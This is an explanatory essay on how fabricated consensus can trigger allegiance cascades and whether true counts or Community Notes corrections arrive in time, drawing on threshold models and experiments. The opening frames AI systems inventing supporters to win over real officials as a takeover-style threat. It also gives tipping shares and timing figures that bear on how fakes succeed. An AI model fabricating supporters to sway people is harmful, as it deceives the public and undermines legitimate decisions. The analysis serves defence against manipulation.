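# Verification Delay and Allegiance Cascades: Whether a True Count of Supporters Can Arrive in Time

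## Why the speed of a true count matters

In an allegiance cascade, people change sides one after another, and each switch makes the next more likely. Revolutions, strikes and bank runs can take this form, as can a late rush of voters to the candidate who seems to be winning. People in a cascade act on what they believe about numbers, so anyone who can fake the numbers may be able to start one. Fake accounts, false counts and staged crowds create a fabricated consensus, a false appearance that many people support something, and some people who see it then join sincerely. A trustworthy count of the real supporters would expose the fabrication, but counting takes time, and people keep joining in the meantime. The verification delay is the time from when a false claim about numbers appears until a trustworthy count is public and believed. The practical question is whether this delay can be short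 enough for the count to matter.

The question arises in AI safety because faking a consensus used to take many people, and an AI system may need few or none. Such a system, or people using one, could invent large numbers of supporters to win over real officials, soldiers, engineers and voters who do not want to stand alone against a movement that seems to have already won. The danger comes from these real recruits, because they can do things invented supporters cannot, such as guard a building. The mechanism is much older than AI, and the theory behind it comes mostly from sociology and economics.

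### Two reasons to follow a crowd

One reason to follow other people is that they may know something. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) works through the simplest case. People choose, one after another, whether to adopt something new. Each has a private hint about whether it is any good, and the hint is right with a probability p somewhat above one half. Each sees what the earlier people chose, but not their hints.

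Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob can infer Ann's hint from her choice, so if she adopted and his own hint is favourable, he adopts too. If his hint is unfavourable, the two cancel and he tosses a coin. Carol comes third. If both adopted, she knows that Ann had a favourable hint and that Bob probably did. Her own hint cannot outweigh that, so she adopts whether it is favourable or not. This is an informational cascade, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on what they privately know. The next person learns nothing from Carol's choice and faces the same problem she did, as does everyone after. A thousand people may adopt on the basis of Ann's hint and Bob's choice, even if Bob tossed a coin.

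Cascades of this kind start early and often settle on the wrong choice. When hints are weak, there is about a 75% chance that a cascade has begun after only two people. When hints are right 70% of the time, the survey's formula gives a cascade about a 75% chance of settling on the correct choice, hardly better than one person deciding alone. Two fake adopters at the front of an unsuspecting line would be enough to start one.

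An audience that suspects fakery is harder to persuade. In *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, Poojary and Berry (2020) let each arrival be a fake with some fixed probability, and every fake reports a purchase. Only honest people report refusals, so rational buyers give a purchase less weight than a refusal. As the share of fakes rises, it takes a longer unbroken run of purchases to start a buying cascade, first two, then three, and so on. Each time the required run gets longer, the fakers' chance of success drops abruptly, so adding fakes can hurt the faker. For example, with hints that are right 70% of the time, their formulas put one such drop at a fake share of about 31%. A worthless item sets off a buying cascade about 37% of the time just below that share and about 21% of the time just above it. However, the result depends on buyers knowing how common fakes are, and people who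 know that already have a good part of the true count.

The other reason to follow numbers is that people on the losing side suffer for it. A worker who strikes alone loses their job, and the last depositor in the queue may find the bank empty. In such cases, the number of people on a side changes the benefit of joining it, regardless of what anyone knows. Economists call this coordination. When Bikhchandani and colleagues add even a small bonus for matching the people in front, Bob stops tossing his coin and copies Ann whatever his hint, as does everyone after him.

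The effect of a true count depends on whether people follow the crowd because they take its behavior as evidence or because they fear sanctions. An informational cascade rests on slight evidence, so one public fact about as informative as a single person's private hint may break it. The survey notes, with reference to the economist Timur Kuran, that outcomes held in place by sanctions against deviants are much more robust. People who learn that the crowd was wrong about the facts can still be punished for breaking with it.

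In politics the two reasons usually occur together. In Susanne Lohmann's model of the Leipzig protests against the East German regime, which the survey summarises, people learn how widespread discontent is from the size of a march, and a larger march also lowers the cost of joining it. People respond to turnout relative to what they expected. A small protest that exceeds expectations can make the next one grow sharply, and a large protest that falls modestly short can end a movement. On this account, someone who inflates a turnout figure distorts the quantity that people act on.

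### One person in a hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled such decisions using thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person will, the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

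If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator breaks the window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as decent citizens watching a lunatic, though the two crowds differ by only one person.

Granovetter's example has no fake rioters, but adding one to his second crowd shows why timing matters. A planted actor pretends to riot beside the instigator. The crowd sees two rioters, so the two people with threshold 2 join. That makes three real rioters, enough for the person with threshold 3 to join, and the riot spreads to all 100. Exposing the actor before those two people join would keep the riot at one person, but exposing him just afterwards would not stop it, because there are already three real rioters.

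Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the process settles where F(r) = r. As long as people believe a fabricated consensus of size f, the rule becomes r(t+1) = F[r(t) + f].

Small differences in F can have large effects, and nobody can observe F in advance. For a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25, Granovetter found that the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the spread of thresholds widens, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Chance also affects the outcome. If crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99%, about 37% of them contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody at the next threshold. So about half the crowds produce one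 rioter or none, even though the city's distribution of thresholds favors riots. Many fabrications would probably fizzle in the same way without a count, but the people deciding whether to start one cannot tell which.

The equation uses the share a person perceives, which can differ from the true share even when everyone is honest. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. The person knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The perceived share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Fakes who pass as friends would also count double.

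### Support that people hide

Thresholds explain how a crowd tips, but not why the tipping so often surprises everyone, including the winners. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, attributed the surprise to preference falsification, in which people misstate their preferences in public because of what others seem to think or might do. People who come to dislike their government keep quiet as long as the opposition looks weak, and their silence helps make it look weak.

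In Kuran's model, each person chooses which side to support in public by weighing reputation and integrity. The reputational rewards of siding with a party grow with its share of support. Professing a view one does not hold hurts, and it hurts more the further that view is from what one believes. Each person ignores the political outcome itself, because one voice hardly affects it. So the larger people expect the opposition to be, the less private discontent it takes for someone to declare for it.

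An equilibrium is a level of opposition that comes about if people expect it. In one of Kuran's worked cases there are three, at 0, 20% and 100%, and the middle one is unstable. If people expect less than 20% opposition, fewer declare themselves than expected, and opposition falls to zero. If they expect more than 20%, opposition grows until everyone has joined. In another case the tipping level is 50% and opposition stops growing at 80%. In a third, where private discontent is mild and the rewards for opposing are poor, the only equilibrium is zero, and no jump in expectations, however large, could start a revolution. Kuran says the stage must be set, so a fabricated consensus can trigger a revolution but cannot create the conditions for one.

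Iran is Kuran's main example. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly predicting the regime's collapse but told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. The theory explains such errors well, but if people hide their preferences successfully, nobody can check beforehand whether the conditions for a collapse are in place, and Kuran does not claim otherwise. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) runs his model on simulated populations to examine why such cascades are possible yet rare.

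Preference falsification also complicates the idea of a true count, because the count could cover either the real people who have publicly taken a side or those who would take it in a secret ballot, which is how Kuran describes a private preference. The two figures can differ widely, and publishing the private one may start a cascade that publishing the public one would have stopped. Accurate numbers therefore guard against fabrication but do not necessarily preserve the status quo. Kuran notes that, in the case with the 20% tipping level, proof that more than a fifth of the population secretly favours the opposition would be enough to bring the government down.

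### The point of no return

Kuran's unstable equilibrium helps to locate the point of no return, after which exposing the false claim no longer restores the earlier situation because real switches now sustain the outcome. In the case with the 20% tipping level, suppose a fabrication persuades people that 25% support the opposition, and real people begin to declare their support a few at a time. If the exposure comes when 10% have really declared, expectations fall to 10%, which is below the tipping level, and those who have declared have reason to withdraw their support. If it comes at 22%, true support is already above the tipping level, and people continue to join even without the fabrication.

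Kuran's model gives the level at which exposure stops working, but not how long a movement takes to grow from 10% to 22%, which could be a month or an afternoon. The point of no return can also come sooner than the model implies if people who have switched cannot switch back. Someone who has publicly denounced a government that is still in power may be safer continuing to oppose it than recanting, even after learning that most of their supposed comrades were invented.

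The verification delay runs against this clock, and it has four parts: noticing the claim, counting, publishing the result, and being believed.

Noticing a fabricated claim can be the longest part of the delay. People don't check a claim they don't suspect, and faster counting does not shorten this part. Somebody has to see the claim, doubt it and think it important enough to test, and all three are harder when the claim is one of many.

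When people talk about verification, they usually mean the counting part. How long counting takes depends heavily on preparation. Without an existing list of eligible people, counters must establish who is real and who appears twice, as well as record which side each person is on. A sample is faster than a full count if there is something to sample from.

The result of a count must be published before it can change anyone's allegiance. Where the cascade depends on coordination, each person must not only hear the result but also know that the others have heard it, because each fears acting alone.

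The last step is for people to believe the count, and they may never do so. Kuran observes that the Shah could not have saved himself with sudden concessions, because nobody would have taken them seriously. A besieged government that says the crowd outside is fake has the same problem, and people may even take the claim as confirmation that it is frightened. They are more likely to believe a count by someone with no stake in the result, but only if they trusted that counter before the trouble began.

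### The race in numbers

How short the delay must be depends on how fast people switch. A toy model makes the relation visible:

dx/dt = r(x + f)(1 − x)

Here x is the real share of supporters, f is the faked share, and r sets how fast people join. The 1 − x who have not yet joined do so at a rate proportional to the support they see, real and faked together. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe an actual movement.

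If the real share starts at 1% and r is 0.693 a day, early support without fakes doubles in one day, and the real share reaches 25% in about 5.0 days. The 25% mark is arbitrary, although experimenters have measured tipping shares for particular groups and tasks. With a faked share of 9%, newcomers initially see 10% support instead of 1%, so growth starts ten times as fast and the real share reaches 25% in about 2.0 days.

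Now let a true count remove all the fakes after one day. By then the real share is already about 10%, where it would have been 2% without them, and the mark comes at about 2.5 days. The fakes brought it forward by three days, and a perfect exposure, believed by everyone, gives back only half a day. Earlier exposures do better:

| Fakes removed | Real share at that moment | Real share reaches 25% |
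|---|---|---|
| Never present | – | 5.0 days |
| After 6 hours | 2.9% | 3.8 days |
| After 12 hours | 5.0% | 3.2 days |
| After 1 day | 10.3% | 2.5 days |
| After 1.5 days | 17.0% | 2.2 days |
| Never removed | – | 2.0 days |

Timing matters because the rate of growth depends on x + f, the real and fake support that newcomers see. At the start, nine tenths of that support is fake, so removing the fakes cuts the rate by 90%. A day later, real supporters outnumber the fakes, and removing the fakes cuts the rate by less than half. By then the fakes have attracted real supporters, whom an audit of accounts will not remove.

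If support doubles every two hours, the times in the table shrink by a factor of twelve. The real share reaches 25% in about 10 hours without fakes and in about 4 hours with them. A count that takes a full day would be fast for a large population, but here it arrives after more than 97% have joined, even without fakes. Whether a count is fast enough in this model therefore depends on the verification delay measured in doubling times, not hours, and a delay of even one doubling time loses most of what exposure could have achieved.

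The model leaves out several things that would change these figures, including people switching back. Everyone in it eventually joins, with or without fakes, so it has no point of no return, only an earlier or later date by which everyone has joined. Where people can leave easily, a late count does more good than the table shows. Granovetter describes a possible reverse bandwagon, in which a few departures shrink the crowd below other members' thresholds, so that they leave too, until the crowd is gone.

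The model also has no social networks, and it treats everyone who has not joined as equally ready to join. Both simplifications probably make the cascade look too reliable. A smooth equation cannot represent the gap left by the missing person with threshold 1, whose absence stopped the riot in the square. When Granovetter and his co-workers added simulated friendships to the crowd with evenly spread thresholds, almost any social structure made the riot of 100 unstable, and for most of the settings they tried, the most common outcome was a single rioter. The altered crowd, which had stopped at one rioter without friendships, rarely went beyond five or ten with them.

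Disbelief has the opposite effect and shortens the delay. The table assumes that everyone believes the count at once, which doesn't happen with a real count. Suppose instead that only half the people believe it, and treat this crudely as cutting the faked share from 9% to 4.5% after the first day. The real share then reaches 25% at about 2.2 days, five hours later than it would without a count. If everyone believed the count, the delay would be thirteen hours.

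## Experiments with false popularity counts

The growth model assumes that people join a crowd at a rate set by its apparent size, even if part of the crowd is fake. Experimenters have tested this by showing people false counts, or planting false supporters among them, and recording what they then choose. These false counts and planted supporters usually attract some real support. Whether that support lasts depends largely on whether people can judge the quality of what they are choosing or benefit mainly from making the same choice as others.

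### A music chart turned upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, built an online market where 12,207 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs they did not know. Some saw no download counts, so their choices showed how much people liked each song on its merits. Others saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In two separate copies of the market, the experimenters let true counts build up and then inverted them. The most popular song swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on through 24 pairs.

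For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, so actual popularity did not fully match the inverted chart. Participants also downloaded fewer songs in total than under an honest chart.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, analyze an earlier music-market experiment with about 14,000 users. They separate the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it, and find that popularity affects only the first. A false chart could therefore lead people to listen to worse songs, but not to like them. That would explain both the lost downloads and the recovery of the best songs, since visitors who scrolled down far enough to find those songs still liked them.

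Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed the inverted markets and reached a more optimistic conclusion than Salganik and Watts. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had favored the song that people liked less. In all 20, and in both copies of the market, the better-liked song's share of new downloads exceeded its displayed share. Even the song that the swap had moved from first place to last got more downloads than its rival from the later half of participants, 75 to 74 in one copy and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended while these recoveries were still under way.

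The two readings are compatible. If the chart falsely credits a song with 80% of a pair's downloads and the song then gets 60% of the new ones, it has gained more real support than it would have under a true count, but not enough to maintain its 80% share.

### When a false lead can sustain itself

Van de Rijt turns this into a general condition. A false lead for option A sustains itself only if

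probability that the next person chooses A ≥ share of earlier choices that went to A

In his example, 15% of people would choose A if they knew nothing about others' choices, but 95% of early choosers happen to pick it. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% of them choose A. Once there are as many newcomers as early choosers, A's overall share is down to 75%, so the next group sees a weaker signal and chooses A even less often. A's lead eventually disappears, even though it influenced every group of newcomers.

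To see whether such a process runs to the end, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online and asked them to make seven choices, each between two options, such as two wallpapers or two film stars running for president. He picked pairs that were hard to choose between, which should make people more open to influence. One group saw no counts. Another saw running counts that began with a false lead of about 93% for the option the first group liked less. The false votes stayed in the count throughout.

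About half of the first 100 people who saw the false lead chose the less-liked option, compared with an average of about 37% among people who saw no counts. The effect then faded, and in all seven cases the better-liked option ended with the majority. The table gives the share choosing the less-liked option over the whole run.

| Choice | No counts | False lead shown | False lead shown, access to options limited |
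|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38.3% | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Wallpaper | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Visual test | 31.2% | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Modern art | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Music | 40.7% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Elections | 39.6% | 42.6% | 53.6% |
| Green ideas | 31.0% | 35.5% | 55.1% |

In the last column, people could choose only options that two randomly picked predecessors had chosen, and the false voters counted as predecessors. If both predecessors had chosen the same option, the program recorded that choice automatically. Under this rule the less-liked option locked in for elections and for green ideas, because fewer and fewer people could choose the alternative. An online feed that shows mostly what is already popular works similarly. People may follow a false majority there because they never see the minority's choice, even if they have little wish to conform.

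Self-correction also takes time, and whether it finishes depends on how many people have yet to choose. Suppose the count starts with 120 false votes for the worse option and 8 for the better one, and 40% of real people choose the worse one. The two options would draw level after about 560 real choices. In a group of 500, everyone would choose while the count still showed the false lead.

A single visible dissenter can make people less likely to go along with a false majority. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing several planted participants give the same wrong answer. They went along with the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Asch's participants could see the lines, so the dissenter supported something they already believed. A lone dissenter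 would probably have less effect where people cannot check the facts themselves.

### One false vote on a comment

In the music market, the experimenters changed a song's position along with its count, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the count alone. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) made a much smaller change on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one false upvote, one false downvote or no false vote.

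The next person to view a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up. The advantage lasted, and these comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. A false downvote attracted further downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting it. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review article, reports that the net effect of a false downvote was slightly positive and not statistically significant.

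The false votes might have changed who voted rather than what voters thought. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could test this because the same users appeared many times in the data. They found little sign that a false upvote attracted a more positive set of voters. A false upvote did raise the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

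The lasting 25% is consistent with van de Rijt's result, which concerned order, because a false vote can permanently inflate a comment's score without putting it above better comments. The contrast between upvotes and downvotes matters for verification. Readers undid the false downvotes without being told they were false, apparently because some of them thought the comment deserved better. Nobody had a similar reason to object to an undeserved upvote. Duncan Watts, commenting on the study for MIT News, thought the difference might reflect a generally positive mood on that site. If readers' motives explain the difference, faked support for a party should be easier to catch when that party has an opponent, since every false supporter of one is a problem for the other.

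The effect of false upvotes also varied by topic. It appeared in comments on politics, culture and society, and business, but not in those on economics, IT, fun and general news. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### Observers who expect fakes

Participants in these experiments had no particular reason to suspect the counts. Poojary and Berry, whose model showed that adding fake buyers can hurt the faker, assume that everyone is suspicious and knows exactly how suspicious to be. With p again the chance that a private hint is right, and ε the chance that any given buyer is a fake, an observer gives each refusal a weight of 1 and each purchase a weight of

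η = log[(p + (1 − p)ε) / (1 − p(1 − ε))] / log[p / (1 − p)]

The first fraction compares how often a purchase appears when the item is good and when it is bad. With no fakes, η is 1. With p at 70% and one buyer in ten fake, it is about 0.8, so a purchase and a refusal no longer cancel because the refusal counts for more. A purchase and two refusals are then enough to start a cascade of refusals, whereas without fakes a purchase must be followed by three.

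This is why a very small share of fakes backfires. When hints are right 70% of the time and there are no fakes, a worthless item sets off a buying cascade about 15.5% of the time. If buyers know that there are a few fakes, the figure drops to about 13.8%. The figure for good items drops further, from about 84% to 75%, so suspicion of fakes also deprives a genuine movement of some followers. The sudden drop depends on all hints having the same strength, so that evidence for and against otherwise balances exactly. Real populations would probably show a smoother change.

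The protection is also limited. By the model's formulas, once more than about 3% of buyers are fake, the worthless item's chance of success exceeds the 15.5% it would have with no fakes. The chance then rises and falls as the required run of purchases gets longer, but it stays above that level. It is about 34% when nearly every buyer is fake. At that point an observer learns almost nothing from each purchase, but there are so many purchases that long unbroken runs are common.

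All of this requires observers to apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, without error. They must also know the true values of p and ε, see every earlier choice in order, and know that everyone else reasons the same way. Poojary and Berry leave less rational observers to future work.

Real people do not behave like this even without fakes. In a laboratory experiment by Goeree and colleagues, which van de Rijt reanalysed, each participant drew a ball from one of two urns and earned money for guessing the urn correctly after seeing everyone's earlier guesses. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants guessed wrong, and when 64% were wrong, 57% did. Participants relied on their own ball more than a perfectly rational person would have, which kept the errors from sustaining themselves. The same habit gives people some protection against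 fakes, even if they don't know how many there are, as long as they have evidence of their own.

### Fakes among people who need to match

People in the music market did not need to match each other's choices, because a song is no worse for being unpopular. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which players did need to match. The study had 194 players in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the program paired members at random, showed each pair a picture of a face, and asked both to type a name for it. Players gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they did not. They saw only their partner's answer, never a count for the whole group.

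Each group soon settled on one name. Planted participants then began typing a different name and kept using it until the end. In the five groups where these plants made up 21% or less of the members, an average of only 6% of the real members were using the new name in the last round, and most of those who had switched earlier had gone back. In the five groups where the plants made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the real members switched. Two of the groups differed by a single plant, and most real members switched only in the group with the extra plant.

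The experimenters' model explains why the change is so abrupt. In it, a person remembers the last 12 or so names they heard and types the most common one. If a fifth of the group are plants and nobody else has switched, the chance that at least six of those 12 names are the new one is about 2%. If a quarter are plants, it is about 5%. The few people who switch by chance then repeat the new name to others. When a fifth are plants, these extra repetitions are too few to matter and people drift back to the old name, but when a quarter are plants, they are just enough to bring in the next few people.

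The plants in this game created a false impression, but they also affected what players earned, since a player who met one and typed the old name lost ten cents. Telling players that a quarter of their partners were plants would not have made those partners any easier to match, so exposing the plants would not have been enough without removing them. The experimenters did not test removal. Their model implies that the old name would come back if fewer than about half of the real members were using the new one when the plants were removed, because people would then hear the new name only from those members. Above that threshold, the new name would stay.

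The 25% figure has become well known, and Centola and colleagues say plainly that they do not expect it to be universal. Earlier theoretical work had put the tipping share at 10%, while observers of women's entry into corporate leadership had suggested 30% or even 40%. In the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the team varied their own model and covered much of this range:

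- With a memory of only four encounters, the tipping share is slightly above 10%. With a memory of 100, it is 40%.
- If people like the new convention twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% can tip the group.
- Group size hardly matters. From 1,000 people to 100,000, the tipping share stays at 24.2%.
- If each person meets only a few of the others, the share drops a little but stays above 20%.

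So a group that has followed a convention for a long time should be harder to tip, and one that secretly dislikes its convention should be much easier to tip. The second prediction agrees with Kuran's account of hidden discontent. It also means that the number of fake supporters a real movement would need is as hard to know beforehand as the discontent itself. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, which reports a large laboratory test of a threshold model, describes predicting when a society will reach its tipping point as a major challenge.

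Centola and colleagues suggest that their results might apply to deliberate manipulation, such as that by the Chinese government's "50 Cent Party", whose members post anonymously on social media to shift the tone of discussion.

### What small stakes leave out

People who change political sides risk more than the participants in these experiments did. A player in the naming game could lose at most ten cents a round, and Van de Rijt paid people a dollar whatever they chose. Nobody knew the participants' names or could punish them later, and a player who regretted switching could switch back in the next round. Van de Rijt excludes bank runs, high-stakes coordination and sanctions against dissenters from his conclusion, because people in those situations may be unable to leave the majority even when they know it is wrong. The same applies to an officer who has joined a coup.

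Higher stakes could make people harder to sway with a false count, as well as harder to sway back. Centola and colleagues note that emotional commitment to an established behavior creates resistance that their game did not include. The closest thing to a political act in the experiments van de Rijt reanalysed is signing a petition. Margetts and colleagues found that 62% of people were willing to sign when a petition had fewer than 100 signatures and 67% when it had more than a million. A false count of a million would therefore have gained about five signatures for every hundred people asked. But signing an online petition takes almost no effort or risk, and the number of other signatures gives the signer little protection or advantage. The experiment cannot show how a false count would affect people who would join a revolt only if they believed it was already winning.

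In the music market, on the news site and in van de Rijt's seven choices, nobody announced during the run that the figures were false, so the results don't show how much a correction would help or how early it must arrive. The false supporters were also only numbers on a screen or strangers who repeatedly typed one name, whereas a fake supporter run by a language model could answer questions and argue.

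## Rumours and corrections on Twitter and X

On Twitter (X since 2023), false claims and their corrections are public and time-stamped. Researchers can therefore measure how late a correction comes and how much difference it still makes, two questions that the experiments with false counts left open. Most of these researchers count reposts, which share a post with the reposter's own followers. Reposting is a much weaker response than changing allegiance, because people also repost things they doubt or find funny. But reposts are how a claim about numbers reaches the people who might act on it.

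### A head start and a higher speed

The best-known study of rumours on Twitter is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It covers about 126,000 cascades of tweets posted from 2006 to 2017, all about stories that fact-checking organisations had investigated. False stories reached more people than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

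Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same data by comparing false cascades with true cascades of equal size. Nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. False stories made larger cascades, and larger cascades are deeper and broader whatever they are about. True and false news seem to spread by much the same mechanism, except that people are somewhat more likely to pass a false story on.

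Neither study compared a rumour with its own correction, so these results do not prove that corrections cannot keep up, though people often cite them as proof. A typical true story in the data was about a different subject. False news outruns true news when people share it more readily, but whether a correction keeps up with its rumour depends largely on when the correction starts. If both double their audience every hour, a correction that starts three hours late will have one eighth of the rumour's audience for as long as the doubling continues.

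Early studies found that this head start lasted most of a day. Zubiaga and colleagues (2016) followed 330 rumour conversations on Twitter during nine news events. True rumours were usually settled quickly, but false ones typically stayed open for more than half a day. Shao and colleagues (2016), who built the tracking system Hoaxy, found that the sharing of fact-checks lagged behind the sharing of misinformation by 10 to 20 hours. Some decisions take far less time. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, note that a false 2013 tweet claiming an explosion had injured Barack Obama wiped $130 billion off share values within minutes.

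### How a Community Note appears

X's main way of correcting rumours is Community Notes, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and opened to users worldwide in December 2022. Volunteers write the corrections and other volunteers decide which ones the public sees. Meta and TikTok have since introduced similar systems.

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading proposes a short note, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors can see it. They rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. If it finds enough, the note appears beneath the post for everyone. If raters of different views reject the note, it gets a negative verdict. Otherwise it stays in a category called "needs more ratings", where most notes remain permanently.

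The algorithm fits a simple equation to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating, and i(rater) adjusts for people who are generous or strict with every note. The last term captures viewpoint. The algorithm infers f(rater) from each person's past ratings, without asking about their politics, and f(note) is the note's slant on the same scale. The remaining term, i(note), is the approval that viewpoint does not explain. It is the note's helpfulness score, which generally must be at least 0.40 for the note to appear.

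Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the average rating is 0.5, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. If everyone rates a note helpful, the equation fits with a slant of 0 and a score of 0.5, so the note appears. If only the +1 raters do, the equation fits with a slant of 0.5 and a score of 0. Another thousand helpful ratings from the +1 side would leave the score at 0, because the slant already accounts for them. The real algorithm adds many refinements to this central idea.

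Community Notes has some protection against a fabricated consensus. A crowd of fake accounts that all take one side cannot get a note published, although fake accounts that have built up a history of rating on both sides perhaps could. The drawback is that either side can block a note by withholding approval, even after the note has appeared. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who had claimed that Hurricane Milton was a manufactured weather event. The influencer asked followers to vote down the note on the post. Within an hour the note received a surge of "unhelpful" ratings, and it then disappeared.

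### Six hours, fifteen hours or fourteen days

Published figures for the speed of Community Notes range from six hours to two weeks. They conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers chose different start and end points for their measurements.

Three studies measured the full delay from the misleading post to the visible note. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts*, found a median of 14.3 hours in the first year of worldwide use. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found 18.1 hours over the 20 months ending in June 2024. The ISD researchers found 15.6 hours for English-language posts from March 2024 to March 2025.

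The six-hour figure comes from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, whose *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026. The figure measures the time from a note's submission to its first verdict, so it excludes the time someone took to see the post, doubt it and write the correction. It also includes rejected notes that the public never saw, because the first verdict may be unfavourable.

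At the other extreme, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) reports that notes in 2025 took an average of 14 days from submission to being published "in a definite way". This can hardly be the time until a note first appears. Even in the slowest of the other studies, the average was 61.4 hours, although it was raised by very late notes and measured from an earlier starting point. DDIA may have timed when a note's status became final. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that locks the status of one type of note after two weeks without changes. If DDIA's data reflect a similar lock, a note could be visible for most of the 14 days.

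| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Post appears | Note visible | Median 14.3 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | Post appears | Note visible | Median 18.1 hours, average 61.4 |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Post appears | Note visible | Median 15.6 hours |
| R Street Institute, human writers | Note submitted | First verdict, favourable or not | Median 6.3 hours |
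| DDIA | Note submitted | Published "in a definite way" | Average 14 days |

Noticing, one of the four parts of the verification delay, seems to take at least as long here as checking. If a verdict takes about six hours and the whole wait is about fifteen, several hours pass before anyone submits the successful note. This is only a rough inference, since the figures come from different years and medians cannot simply be subtracted.

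These delays cover only posts that eventually got a visible note, and most posts that somebody tried to correct never did. In Chuai and colleagues' data, contributors proposed notes on 237,677 posts, but a note appeared on only 36,073 of them, about 15%. Some of the notes that never appeared were wrong or unnecessary.

Both problems get worse in a crisis. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about the storms, which together had over 111 million views. Only 10% displayed a note, and the notes took about 46 hours to appear. In a similar sample of false claims about the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% displayed one. The samples are small, and ISD chose posts that were already popular, but popular posts matter most when people are deciding what to do.

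### A strong effect that comes late

When a note does appear, people share the tweet less. Renault and colleagues compared 575 tweets whose notes had just reached the 0.40 threshold for display with 711 whose notes had just missed it. The notes in the two groups were about equally good, so any later difference in retweets probably comes from displaying them. Hourly retweets fell by 49% relative to the comparison group. X did not demote tweets with notes at the time, so the fall reflects readers' choices.

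A second method gave nearly the same answer. The researchers matched 1,700 tweets with others that had spread almost identically until the note appeared. After that, the tweets with notes gained an average of 594 retweets, compared with the 1,250 expected from their matches.

Yet the notes reduced the tweets' total spread by only 16% to 21%. About half of a tweet's retweets come in its first five hours and about 80% in its first 16. The total effect is roughly

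share of total spread prevented = share of reposts still to come × reduction in later reposts

A note that appears after 15 hours would prevent about 10% of shares (20% × 50%). The measured effect was larger because the most visible tweets tended to get their notes sooner. A note after five hours would prevent about 25%. Even a note present from the first minute would prevent only about half, since many people share a claim despite the correction beneath it.

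Chuai and colleagues reached similar conclusions with far more data, using 237,677 posts that had been reposted more than 431 million times. They matched each post that had a visible note with a similar post that did not, and compared how the two spread before and after the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by 62%, but total reposts in the first 36 hours by only 15.3%. Half of those reposts came within about six hours, when only 13.5% of the successful notes had appeared.

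They also estimated that notes would prevent 53% of all reposts if every note appeared two hours after its post. The benefit shrinks with each further hour of delay, and after 24 hours it is too small to distinguish from zero. This is partly because late notes are also weaker. Notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post reduced later reposts by 68%, and those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours reduced them by 46%.

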